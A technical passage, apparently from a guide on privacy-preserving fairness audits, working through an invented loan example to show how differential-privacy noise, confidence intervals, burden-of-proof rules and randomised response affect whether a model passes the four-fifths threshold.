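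The secret in a fairness audit is usually each applicant's group, which exact group sizes alone can reveal. If group B has 1,000 members in one report and 1,001 in the next, an attacker who knows that only one person joined the data in between can tell that this person is in B. Shoham and Ligett note that when group sizes are not public, the analyst can use part of the privacy budget to estimate them. The noisy table above already gives these estimates, because a group's estimated size is the sum of its two noisy counts.

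An audit can safely use the smaller noise in one case, when there are only two groups and the only reader is the operator, which already knows every decision. The auditor can publish noisy counts for B alone, and the operator can subtract them from its own totals to get A's. Moving an applicant from one group to the other then changes either B's approvals or B's refusals by one, and no other published count, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough. With three groups this noise is too small, because moving a person from B to C changes a count in each.

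### The loan audit at ε = 1

At ε = 1 the typical noise is about 2.8 people per count. This is one possible result for the full loan data, rounded to whole people:

| Group | Approved, exact | Approved, noisy | Refused, exact | Refused, noisy | Impact ratio, exact | Impact ratio, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,003 | 4,000 | 3,999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 430 | 428 | 570 | 571 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
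| C | 26 | 29 | 34 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

B's ratio is unchanged to two decimals, but C's has risen from 0.87 to 0.94. With the opposite sign on the noise in every count, C's ratio would have been 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who reads these figures as exact could pass or fail the model on C because of noise equivalent to three or four people. Deciding from noisy counts requires a confidence interval, which the next section explains.

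C's figures were uncertain before the auditor added any noise. These are the typical errors in each selection rate, in percentage points:

| Group | Applicants | Sampling error | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Privacy noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| B | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 34 |

Quadrupling the number of applicants halves the sampling error but cuts the error from privacy noise to a quarter. Shoham and Ligett therefore conclude that privacy noise is a serious problem mainly where sampling error already is one. In their calculations, when both counts were at least 50 and ε was above 1, the ratio of the noisy counts was very likely within 0.1 of the true ratio.

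Their conclusion holds at moderate values of ε, but at ε = 0.1, privacy noise exceeds sampling error even for group B, which has a thousand members. The conclusion also assumes that the auditor wants to learn about the model's general behaviour. If the auditor only wants to know how the lender treated these 60 people last quarter, the exact figures have no sampling error, so privacy noise is the only source of error.

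Dividing by a noisy count also introduces a small bias, because the ratio becomes very large when noise pushes the denominator close to zero. Shoham and Ligett deal with this by replacing any denominator below 1 with 1, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. They find that the bias is negligible once ε times the denominator exceeds 10. A's 4,000 approvals meet this condition even at ε = 0.1, but C's 26 would not, which is a good reason to use the largest group as the reference.

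The noisy table greatly weakens the two-model attack, because the attacker now has to detect one extra approval in B's column through noise of about 2.8 people in each table. But two tables at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure of the target's group could, at worst, become 88% sure. If the developers wanted 400 tables and the auditor wanted to keep the total at ε = 1, the scale of the noise in each table would have to be 800. An auditor using differential privacy therefore can't answer unlimited questions, and a later section covers how to ration them. The auditor can send the same noisy table again without using more of the privacy budget, but adding fresh noise to the same counts does use more.

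### Adding noise to the final figure

The auditor wants only one ratio but adds noise to six counts because a ratio would need a lot of noise if it were protected directly. The usual methods set the noise for the worst case, and in some possible dataset a single person can change the ratio enormously.

The impact ratio of B to A is most sensitive to one applicant's data when the lender approves all of B and only one applicant from A. The ratio is then 1 ÷ (1/8,000) = 8,000, and a second approval in A would cut it to 4,000. The sensitivity is therefore 4,000, so at ε = 1 the auditor would have to add noise of that scale to a ratio of 0.86. Shoham and Ligett give the general result and point out that larger samples increase the sensitivity.

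Taking the logarithm of the ratio first helps, because going from one approval to two changes it by only log 2, or about 0.69. The auditor adds noise of scale 0.69/ε to the logarithm and then converts back. At ε = 1, half of all results would be wrong by a factor of more than 1.6, which for a true ratio of 0.86 means below 0.53 or above 1.39. More applicants would not help, because the noise doesn't depend on their number. Both calculations assume public group sizes, and keeping groups secret would require even more noise.

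The parity gap cannot exceed 1, so its worst case is milder. Hamman and colleagues show that its sensitivity is slightly over one half, which occurs when one group has only two members and one of them moves to the other group. Noise of scale 0.5 is still far too large to measure a gap of 0.07.

Smooth sensitivity is an attempt to avoid paying for such unlikely cases. In the actual loan data, changing one person's group can change the gap between A and B by at most 1/8,001 + 1/1,000, or about 0.0011. The auditor can't simply set the noise from this number, because it depends on the data and the amount of noise could itself reveal something. Smooth sensitivity also considers other possible datasets but gives them less weight the more people's groups would have to change to reach them:

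smooth sensitivity = the largest value, over all k, of e^(−βk) × (the most one person could change the gap after k others had changed group)

The number β controls how quickly the weights fall. Attribute-Conceal, a method by Hamman and colleagues, uses smooth sensitivity with β = ε/6 for a single query. The dataset in which B has only two members is 998 changes away from the real one, so its weight is practically zero and the smooth sensitivity stays at 0.0011. The method then adds noise equal to the smooth sensitivity times 6/ε times a random number from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. At ε = 1, half of the results are off by more than 0.007, and about one in sixteen is off by more than 0.07, the size of the gap itself.

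The following table compares the methods for groups A and B at ε = 1:

| Method | Figure | True value | Half of all results are off by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | Impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| Noise on the ratio | Impact ratio | 0.86 | 2,800 |
| Noise on the logarithm | Impact ratio | 0.86 | a factor of 1.6 |
| Noisy counts | Parity gap | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Laplace noise on the gap | Parity gap | 0.07 | 0.35 |
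| Attribute-Conceal | Parity gap | 0.07 | 0.007 |

Noisy counts give the most accurate estimates of both figures, and both can be computed from one table. For the gap, Attribute-Conceal is far more accurate than Laplace noise, but its error is about six times as large as that of noisy counts.

Hamman and colleagues compared Attribute-Conceal only with adding Laplace noise to the gap. In a test with 100 people from the Adult dataset and 40 queries at ε = 10, they report average errors of 0.012 for Attribute-Conceal and 0.237 for Laplace noise. Both errors are much smaller than the paper's formulas imply. With ten Black people among the 100, the formulas give a noise scale of 9 for Attribute-Conceal and 2 for Laplace, although the gap can only lie between −1 and 1. The formulas also imply that Laplace noise should be more accurate in this setting, because smooth sensitivity loses its advantage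 when many queries share the budget and one group is small. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence for using Attribute-Conceal.

The same experiments suggest that noise stops the reconstruction attack. At ε = 10, the attacker did no better than guessing. Even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, recovery fell from 100% to 67%. This shows only that one attack failed, and a better one might succeed at such a high ε.

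In a broader comparison for ratios of counts, Shoham and Ligett tested noisy counts against noise on the logarithm, smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release. In propose-test-release, the analyst guesses how much one person could change the result, checks the guess privately, and publishes nothing if the check fails. Smooth sensitivity did well when the denominator was small relative to the numerator, but only with the allowance δ set to one divided by the group's size, which is far too lenient. With stricter δ and small samples, noisy counts were the most accurate at almost every ε. They beat propose-test-release even though Shoham and Ligett set that method's guess using full knowledge of the true data, which no real auditor could do.

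## Deciding from noisy counts whether the model passes

The simplest rule, comparing the noisy impact ratio with 0.80, makes too many mistakes. Group C's exact ratio is 0.87, yet at ε = 1 the noise alone pushes the published figure below 0.80 about one time in seven. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, found the same problem in the US rules that decide which districts must offer ballots in a minority language. When they added noise to the census counts, wrong decisions were most common in districts close to the threshold. They also prove that a simple cut-off on a noisy count can be wrong up to half the time. An auditor therefore needs to know how far the noisy ratio may be from the true one, and needs a verdict for cases too close to call.

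### A confidence interval for the impact ratio

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here the true value is the ratio the model would produce over a very large number of similar applicants. Shoham and Ligett work with the logarithm of the ratio, because its errors are more symmetrical. The variance of the logarithm (its typical error, squared) has two parts:

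sampling error = 1/X − 1/n + 1/Y − 1/m

privacy noise = σ² × (1/X² + 1/Y²)

X and Y are the two groups' noisy approval counts, n and m are the group sizes, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each count, which is 2b² for Laplace noise of scale b. The noisy ratio of approval rates is (X/n)/(Y/m), and L is its logarithm. The variance of L is approximately the sum of a sampling part, 1/X − 1/n + 1/Y − 1/m, and a noise part, σ²/X² + σ²/Y². If s is the square root of that sum, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from e^(L − 1.96s) to e^(L + 1.96s).

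This formula treats the group sizes as public, but in the loan audit each group's size, N, is the sum of its noisy approvals, X, and its noisy refusals. One extra approval raises log X by about 1/X and log N by about 1/N, so it raises the log of the selection rate by 1/X − 1/N. One extra refusal lowers it by 1/N. The noise in the two counts is independent, so the squared effects add up:

variance of the log of one group's rate = (1/X − 1/N) + σ² × [(1/X − 1/N)² + 1/N²]

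The variance of the log ratio is the sum of this expression for the two groups. With noise of scale 2/ε, σ² is 8/ε².

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (Lin, Bun and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar result for a single rate, but adds separate noise to the count and to the group size. In the loan table, the noise in the approvals also enters the group size, so part of it cancels in the approval rate.

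For group B at ε = 1, the sampling part is 0.00145 and the privacy part is 0.00002, so s is 0.038. The log of 0.86 is −0.151, and the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.93. These are the results for both groups, centred on the exact ratios so that only the widths differ:

| Group | Without noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (1,000 people) | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| C (60 people) | 0.65 to 1.16 | 0.62 to 1.20 | 0.18 to 4.08 |

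In a real audit, the noise also shifts the centre of the interval. C's ratio in the last section's noisy table is 0.94, which gives an interval of 0.69 to 1.26.

At ε = 1, the privacy noise barely changes B's interval and widens C's by about an eighth. At ε = 0.1, it widens both intervals noticeably. An auditor who forgot to account for the noise would still report an interval as narrow as 0.80 to 0.93 for B, but such intervals would contain the true ratio only about 78% of the time.

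At ε = 0.1, C's figure is useless and its interval in the table is unreliable. The noise makes C's number of approvals negative about 14% of the time, which leaves no meaningful rate to report. Lin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the normal approximation behind such intervals is reasonable when the typical noise in the denominator is less than a tenth of the denominator itself. In the loan table, the typical noise in a group's size is 4/ε people, so a group needs at least 40/ε members, which is 40 people at ε = 1 and 400 at ε = 0.1.

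Shoham and Ligett checked their own intervals on simulated groups of 150 people. For ε between 0.5 and 2, the intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time. They also tried real data, including a 1948 trial of streptomycin with 107 tuberculosis patients. There, the average width of the interval rose from 0.46 without noise to 0.67 at ε = 1 and to 141 at ε = 0.5. A typical interval at ε = 0.5 would be only about 1.1 wide. The average is so large because a handful of the 100,000 random draws pushed a count of 38 almost to zero. (The paper gives the scale of the noise as 1/ε, but the widths it reports fit 2/ε, the scale used in the loan audit.)

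Privacy noise is the only source of error in answering the narrower question of how the lender treated C's 60 members last quarter. At ε = 1, it turns an exact answer of 0.87 into an interval of about 0.74 to 1.01.

### The group size at which privacy noise equals sampling error

Setting the two parts of the variance equal for one group, and writing p for its selection rate, gives the group size at which privacy noise and sampling error are the same:

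N = σ² × [p² + (1 − p)²] ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

At B's selection rate of 43% and σ² = 8/ε², this is (8/ε²) × 0.51 ÷ 0.245, or about 17/ε² people. That is about 17 people at ε = 1, 67 at ε = 0.5 and 1,700 at ε = 0.1. Privacy increases the error in a group's log rate by 41% if the group is this size and by 5% if it is ten times as large.

Models that select few people need larger groups:

| Selection rate | Group size at ε = 1 | Group size at ε = 0.1 |
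|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 1,600 |
| 43% | 17 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 73 | 7,300 |
| 1% | 790 | 79,000 |

In every row, about 8/ε² people in the group receive the favourable decision, which is easier to remember than the table. If the model selects more than half the group, about 8/ε² is instead the number of people it refuses.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulating auditors who receive only noisy tables of predictions and outcomes for each racial group. The auditors tested one model that predicted reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and another that predicted who in New York had public health insurance. Their fairness figures were reliable unless ε was below 0.05 or the sample had fewer than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, they needed an ε of about 0.5. The study set the sensitivity at 1, so its ε of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of 1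 in the loan audit.

A group above the 17/ε² line can still be far too small for a useful audit, because the rule compares two errors and both may be large. Group C has more than three times the required 17 people at ε = 1, but its interval runs from well below the four-fifths threshold to well above parity.

### Why some measures make disparities look too large

The noise in each count averages to zero, so the signed parity gap, rate(A) − rate(B), is nearly unbiased. Many audits report the absolute gap instead. If the two true rates are equal, errors in either direction then produce a positive number. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, a 2022 survey, explains more generally that unbiased noise can still bias the result of any nonlinear calculation.

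If the lender's model selected A and C at exactly 50% each, sampling error alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 5.2 percentage points in the published figures. Adding noise at ε = 1 would raise it to about 5.8 points.

The problem gets worse when the auditor compares many groups and reports the largest rate minus the smallest. With 20 groups of 60 people, all with a true rate of 50%, the highest observed rate at ε = 1 would typically be about 64% and the lowest about 36%. The reported gap would be about 27 points, compared with 24 without privacy noise. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest would be 0.57, far below four-fifths, even though the model treats every group the same.

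Distances between whole distributions have the same upward bias. An auditor of a scoring model might divide the scores into bands, take the difference between two groups' shares in each band, add up the absolute differences, and halve the total. If groups the size of A and B had identical distributions, this distance would average about 4 points with ten bands, with or without noise at ε = 1. With 100 bands, it would average about 13 points without noise and 17 with it. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) makes a related point about another distribution-level measure, that an auditor needs more data to certify that the groups are alike when the categories are finer. Coarser bands reduce the bias, but they may hide a real difference inside a band. Meta's audit of housing advertisements, which a later section covers, measured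 this kind of bias.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of differences between groups and found that all of them exaggerate. For the variance of the rates across groups they give an exact expression:

expected observed variance = true variance + average error variance of the groups

The auditor can therefore subtract an estimate of the last term. In the example of 20 equal groups, the observed variance would average 0.0053, with 0.0042 from sampling error and 0.0011 from privacy noise. Subtracting both leaves zero, which is the correct value. The privacy part is easy to estimate because the auditor knows how much noise was added to each count. If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero, which brings back a little of the bias.

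Lum and colleagues warn that bootstrapping, a common way to put an interval around such a figure, adds sampling error a second time because it recalculates the figure on many new samples drawn from the observed data. In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups that the model served equally well, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. Correcting for both rounds of sampling raised coverage to over 99%. On the Adult income data, uncorrected intervals suggested that a model's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

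Other measures have no equally simple correction. For these, the auditor can simulate a model with equal rates across groups, using the published group sizes and noise, and report the result beside the real one. "31 points, against 27 expected with no disparity" is much more informative than "31 points" alone.

Keeping the gap's sign also helps, and it shows which group the model favours. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses signed gaps for the second reason, but its definition takes the largest gap over all pairs of groups, which brings the upward bias back.

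### Pass, fail or undecided

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes. The auditor first sets a tolerance band. For the four-fifths threshold, the band is 0.80 to 1.25, since 1.25 is the same disparity with the groups swapped. The model passes if the whole interval lies inside the band and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the data are insufficient to decide.

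The 90% interval, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, is appropriate here. It keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at 5% or less, because a model that breaches the tolerance is either above or below the band and can pass only at that end. At ε = 1, group B's 90% interval starts at 0.807 and its 95% interval at 0.798, so B passes with the 90% interval but is undecided with the 95% one. The auditor has to fix the level before seeing the data, along with the groups and the tolerance.

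For a group of 1,000 at ε = 1, a ratio above about 0.85 passes, a ratio below about 0.75 fails, and anything in between is undecided. The higher cut-off described earlier reduced B's ratio to 0.78, but the interval is 0.72 to 0.84, so one quarter's data would not be enough to decide whether the model passes.

Group C is in a worse position. It would fail only if the lender had approved 15 or fewer of its 60 members, compared with the 30 expected at A's approval rate. At ε = 1, it could not pass with any number of approvals. Without privacy noise, exactly 30 approvals would be just enough to pass, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.24, but at ε = 1 the interval widens to 0.79 to 1.27.

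How often a compliant model passes depends on how far it is from the threshold. If B's long-run ratio is 0.86, B passes in about 60% of audits without noise, 59% at ε = 1 and 33% at ε = 0.1. To raise this to 80%, group B would need the following number of applicants:

| Privacy | Applicants needed in B |
|---|---|
| No noise | 1,840 |
| ε = 1 | 1,860 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2,900 |

Huang and Hooker's formula for planning the sample size from a pilot study assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of people. The variance from privacy noise falls faster as the number of people grows, so the figures above include it as a separate term.

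The normal approximation is doubtful for small groups and small ε, and for these cases an auditor can use simulation. Pareek, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints*, developed a method for comparing two rates:

1. Take each group's noisy rate.
2. Draw a random sampling error and a random amount of privacy noise for each group.
3. Find the true rates that would have produced the noisy ones under those draws.
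4. Record the difference between the two rates, and repeat 1,000 times.
5. Declare the groups equivalent if the middle 90% of the differences lies inside the tolerance.

In Pareek and colleagues' tests, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the rate of false passes stayed near or below 5% at every ε. With an ε of at least 0.5, the method recognised equivalent groups about as often as the ordinary test without noise. At lower values, it recognised them much less often when the groups had 400 people or fewer. The method treats group sizes as public, so a loan auditor would have to add noise to the refusals as well. The auditor could then use the same simulated rates to calculate an interval for the ratio.

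### Who has to prove what

The three-outcome rule is a compromise between two older ones. An auditor can presume that the model complies and fail it only on clear evidence of a violation, or presume that it does not comply and pass it only on clear evidence that it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the choice to a legal presumption, which decides who bears the burden of proof. The loan data show how much depends on it:

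| Case | 90% interval | Auditor must prove a violation | Operator must prove compliance | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, ε = 1 | 0.81 to 0.92 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 to 0.95 | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| B after the higher cut-off, ε = 1 | 0.72 to 0.84 | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| C, ε = 1 | 0.66 to 1.14 | Pass | Fail | Undecided |

When the auditor has to prove a violation, weak data favour the operator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that this gives operators a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Its example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a "statistically significant" audit without specifying what the auditor should presume.

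Privacy noise creates a second incentive of the same kind. An operator that sets its own ε can choose a very small one, describe it as strong protection for applicants, and make violations almost impossible to prove. If C's true ratio were 0.60, an auditor would have roughly a 43% chance of proving a violation without noise, 35% at ε = 1, and little more than the 5% false-alarm rate at ε = 0.1.

Putting the burden on the operator reverses these incentives. Huang and Hooker consider this the right standard for a regulatory audit, since the operator then gains by supplying more data. But the operator also gains by choosing a large ε, which weakens its applicants' privacy. A lender with only 60 applicants from C would fail however fairly it treated them, which might encourage it to merge C with a larger group.

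The three-outcome rule seems the best of these options, provided that "undecided" has consequences. Huang and Hooker say it should lead to more data collection or a follow-up procedure agreed in advance. Without such consequences, an undecided model would in effect pass. Someone other than the operator should also set ε, or it should at least be fixed before anyone sees the results, because the operator has a reason to pick a convenient value under either burden of proof.

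Huang and Hooker applied their rule to public price quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all 34 failed. Drivers in mostly minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in comparable white ones. The insurance industry disputes the measure of risk used in the comparison, and Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method. Still, the result shows that a demanding standard of proof can produce clear verdicts when there are enough data.

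### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Audit reports often say that a test found no statistically significant difference between groups. Such a test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the groups' rates are equal. If they don't, either the rates are similar or the data are too weak to tell. C's 95% interval at ε = 1 includes 1.00, so the difference between C and A is not significant. But the interval also includes 0.65, which would be a serious disparity. More noise makes this problem worse because it widens the interval, and a wide enough interval includes 1.00 however large the disparity is.

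Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.99. B is a milder case, since its interval excludes 1.00, which means the lender approves B less often than A, but the ratio is within the four-fifths tolerance. A test for any difference would flag B and clear C, even though the evidence that the model meets the threshold is much stronger for B.

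Two groups' selection rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so an overlap does not show equal treatment, though some reports treat it as a sign of it. For example, two groups of 1,000 with selection rates of 50% and 45% have 95% intervals of 46.9% to 53.1% and 41.9% to 48.1%. These overlap, but the difference is significant when tested directly, because the errors in the two rates are independent and will rarely both be large in the directions that would close the gap. An auditor should therefore calculate one interval for the ratio or the gap itself.

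### Small groups and many comparisons

The noise added for privacy reduces accuracy mainly for small groups. In the loan audit at ε = 1, it accounts for about 2% of the variance in B's ratio and over 20% of the variance in C's. This difference may not be apparent from the total sample size. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes judging whether an audit has enough data by the size of its smallest group, which also guards against operators who change the mix of groups in the sample.

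Groups shrink quickly when the auditor combines characteristics. If the auditor split C by sex and five age bands, each cell would have about six people, well below the 17 at which noise equals sampling error. Lum and colleagues found that even in the Adult data, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 members. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one member.

Even without privacy noise, a small sample can show a gap in the wrong direction. In Zaccour and colleagues' parole example, the model's true gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. Sampling error alone would probably produce fewer reversals, since the study also retrained the model for each repetition. For group C, the chance of a gap in the wrong direction is about 15% without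 privacy noise and 18% at ε = 1.

Leaving small groups out of the report avoids misleading figures, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. Merging them with other groups can hide a disparity that affects only one. Pooling several quarters keeps each group separate, but it requires the model to stay the same. If C's ratio stayed at 0.87, the lender would need about ten quarters of applicants, published as one table at ε = 1, before C's whole interval was above 0.80, and few models go unchanged for two and a half years. The result for a group like C may therefore remain "undecided" for as long as the model is in use, and the auditor would have to look for other evidence, such as a review of individual refusals.

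Auditing more groups also raises the chance that at least one fails wrongly. Suppose 20 groups all have a true ratio of exactly 0.80 and each has a 5% chance of failing wrongly. The chance that at least one fails is then about 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of groups, which gives each group a 0.25% chance of failing wrongly. A group of 1,000 at ε = 1 would then fail only if its measured ratio were below about 0.71, rather than 0.75.

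Passes do not need this correction if the model passes only when every group does. A model that truly breaches the tolerance for one group can pass only if that group passes, which already has at most a 5% chance of happening. But this rule also makes it harder for fair models to pass. If each of 20 groups has an 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. An audit of many groups should therefore publish a verdict for each group as well as one for the model, because otherwise nearly every large audit will end undecided.

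Testing the same model every quarter multiplies the number of comparisons again. Repeated audits need tests designed for them, such as the betting method of Chugg and colleagues, which a later section describes.

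## Adding the noise on each user's side

The central model requires someone to hold every applicant's true group, which is impossible where the law or the applicants won't allow it. A central store of labels can also leak in a data breach. Juarez and Korolova (2022) point out in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* that for models that run on people's phones, there may be no obvious party to hold the labels. The alternative is the local model, in which each person's device randomises their group label before sending it.

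### Randomised response

The standard local method began as a survey technique in 1965, meant to stop people from evading embarrassing questions. With two groups, the device reports the true group with probability p and the other group with probability q:

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

q = 1 ÷ (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the device reports the true group 73% of the time. A report of "B" is p ÷ q = e times as likely from a member of B as from a member of A, the most that differential privacy allows at this ε. With k groups, the device reports the true group with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1) and each of the others with probability 1 ÷ (e^ε + k − 1). At ε = 1, the chance of a true report falls to 58% with three groups and 35% with six.

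More elaborate local methods help mainly when there are many categories. Randomised response is the best local method when the number of categories, k, is below 3e^ε + 2, according to *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2026). At ε = 1, this covers up to ten groups, which is enough for most audits.

Randomised labels are still sensitive if someone stores them beside people's names. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn uses an ε of 4.5, which leaves about 95% of answers unchanged, and that it rejected a design that would have kept a table of deliberately falsified race data.

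### Recovering the true figures

We return to the invented lender, leaving out group C for now. The lender knows its own decisions, so applicants need to randomise only their group. Of the 4,430 approved applicants, 430 belong to B. At ε = 1, about 314 of those 430 report B, but so do about 1,076 of the 4,000 approved applicants from A.

An auditor who treated the reported groups as the true ones would get selection rates of 0.497 for A and 0.482 for B. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.97 when it is really 0.86, because three-quarters of the people who report B belong to A. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that randomised response cannot increase the largest gap between any two groups' rates. They count this as an advantage when preparing data to train a model, but in an audit it can hide a disparity.

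The auditor can correct for the false reports using p and q. If X of n approved applicants belong to B, the expected number of reports of B is:

expected reports = p × X + q × (n − X)

Replacing the expected number with the actual number, R, and solving for X gives:

estimated X = (R − q × n) ÷ (p − q)

With 1,390 reports, the corrected count is (1,390 − 0.269 × 4,430) ÷ 0.462, or 430. The auditor does the same for the refused applicants and calculates selection rates from the corrected counts. The formula also works for k groups, with the p and q given above. Like any post-processing, the correction uses none of the privacy budget.

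### How much accuracy is lost

Dividing by p − q also magnifies the random error in R. Suppose an auditor surveys N people to estimate a group's share of the population, and write φ for the expected share of reports naming that group. The variance of the corrected estimate is:

variance = φ × (1 − φ) ÷ [N × (p − q)²]

At ε = 1 with two groups, this is 4.7 times the variance without randomisation if the group is half the population, 10 times if it is a ninth (B's share here), and 94 times if it is 1%. The increase is larger for smaller groups because most of the reports naming them are false.

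In the loan audit, the typical error in B's count of approvals is 64 people, compared with 2.8 for the noisy table in the central model. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, give the general rule. The error in a count of n people is proportional to √n ÷ ε in the local model but only to 1 ÷ ε in the central one. This table shows the effect on B's selection rate, in percentage points at ε = 1, if A grows in proportion to B:

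| Applicants in B | Sampling error | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.46 |

Local noise stays about three times as large as sampling error however many people apply, whereas central noise shrinks relative to sampling error as the number of applicants grows. B's 95% interval for the impact ratio widens from 0.80–0.93 to 0.67–1.10, so the verdict changes from a pass to undecided. Exact labels for a random 850 of the lender's 9,000 applicants would be about as informative. For B to have an 80% chance of passing, both groups would have to be about 18 times as large, compared with less than twice as large in the central model.

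### Small groups and negative counts

With all three groups in the audit, about 954 of the 4,456 approved applicants would report C at ε = 1, but only 15 of them would belong to it. The corrected count for C has a typical error of 75 people and the true count is 26, so the estimate is negative more than a third of the time.

Pinzón and colleagues compare three ways of removing negative values. Suppose the approved applicants send 2,420 reports of A, 1,116 of B and 920 of C, which is unlucky for C but not unusual:

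| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 4,000 | 430 | 26 |
| Plain correction | 4,052 | 471 | −67 |
| Set negatives to zero and rescale the rest | 3,992 | 464 | 0 |
| Move to the nearest valid set of counts | 4,018 | 438 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4,006 | 450 | 0 |

The last method, maximum likelihood, finds the counts that make the observed reports most probable. Analysts used to approximate these counts with thousands of repeated calculations, but Pinzón and colleagues prove that a short formula gives them exactly. In their tests, moving to the nearest valid counts was most accurate when a few categories held most people, and rescaling was most accurate when people were spread evenly. Maximum likelihood was never the worst of the three, so they recommend it as the default.

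Those tests used at least 50 categories, far more than most audits use. None of the three methods helps with C, because an estimate of zero approvals would give C a selection rate of zero and suggest extreme discrimination. The auditor should base the interval on the plain correction, which is unbiased, and report C as undecided.

### Measuring how well a model works for each group

The lender knows its decisions, but some operators don't know how their model performs for each person. In federated learning, phones train a shared model without uploading their data, and each phone can check the model's accuracy on its owner's own data. That accuracy may itself hint at the owner's group if the model works worse for some groups. Juarez and Korolova therefore randomise both. Each phone holds a group and a performance score between −1 and 1, and does the following:

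1. It randomises the group, using a budget of ε₁.
2. If the reported group is false, it replaces the score with zero.
3. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε₂ to the score.
4. It sends the group and the noisy score together.

To estimate a group's average score, the auditor adds up the scores reported for that group and divides the total by the product of the group's size and the probability that a phone reports its true group. Phones that report the wrong group add only noise, which averages to zero. With two groups, the reported pair of group and score satisfies differential privacy with ε equal to the larger of ε₂ and ε₁ + ε₂/2, so the best split is ε₂ = ε and ε₁ = ε/2.

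Juarez and Korolova calculate that, for two groups of equal size, ten million phones and an ε of 2.56 keep the error in the gap below 0.01 with 99% probability. With a hundred million phones, they calculate that the required ε falls to 0.71.

These figures come from a version that adds a different amount of noise when a phone reports a false group. That version isn't differentially private for any finite ε. An extreme score is far more likely under the larger noise scale, so it can reveal whether the phone reported its true group. The published proof covers only equal noise. With equal noise, ten million phones still meet the target at ε = 2.56, but a hundred million need an ε of about 0.93 rather than 0.71.

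In another respect, the figures are too pessimistic. They rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which is very loose because it holds for any distribution of errors. Errors summed over this many phones closely follow a bell curve, so about 600,000 phones would be enough at ε = 2.56. In Juarez and Korolova's simulation of ten million phones with a nominal ε of 1, the average error was 0.0008, well below the bound of 0.0118.

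The error is again much larger for small groups, and the paper finds that it grows quickly when a group has less than 1% of the phones. With ten million phones at ε = 2.56, the typical error in the gap is about 0.001 for two equal groups, 0.02 if one group has 1% of the phones, and 0.2 if it has 0.1%. The error grows because nearly all the reports labeled with the small group come from phones outside it.

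The auditor also needs to know each group's size. The estimate divides by that size, so overstating it by 10% lowers the group's average score by 9%. Juarez and Korolova suggest that a rough figure is enough because using one hardly changes the noise, but it is safer to estimate the sizes from the same randomised labels.

### A mistake in the randomised-response variant

Juarez and Korolova also propose a variant that replaces the Laplace noise with a second randomised response. The phone randomly converts its score to +1 or −1, so that the average result equals the score, and then flips the result with some probability. They state in Theorem 5 that this variant's ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂.

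A calculation contradicts this. If both budgets are 1, a phone in group A with a score of 1 reports "A, +1" with probability 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534. A phone in group B reports the same pair with probability 0.269 × 0.5 = 0.134, because it has to misreport its group, and its score then becomes zero, which is reported as +1 half the time. The ratio is 3.97, but an ε of 1 allows at most e, or 2.72. The true ε is ln 3.97, or about 1.38.

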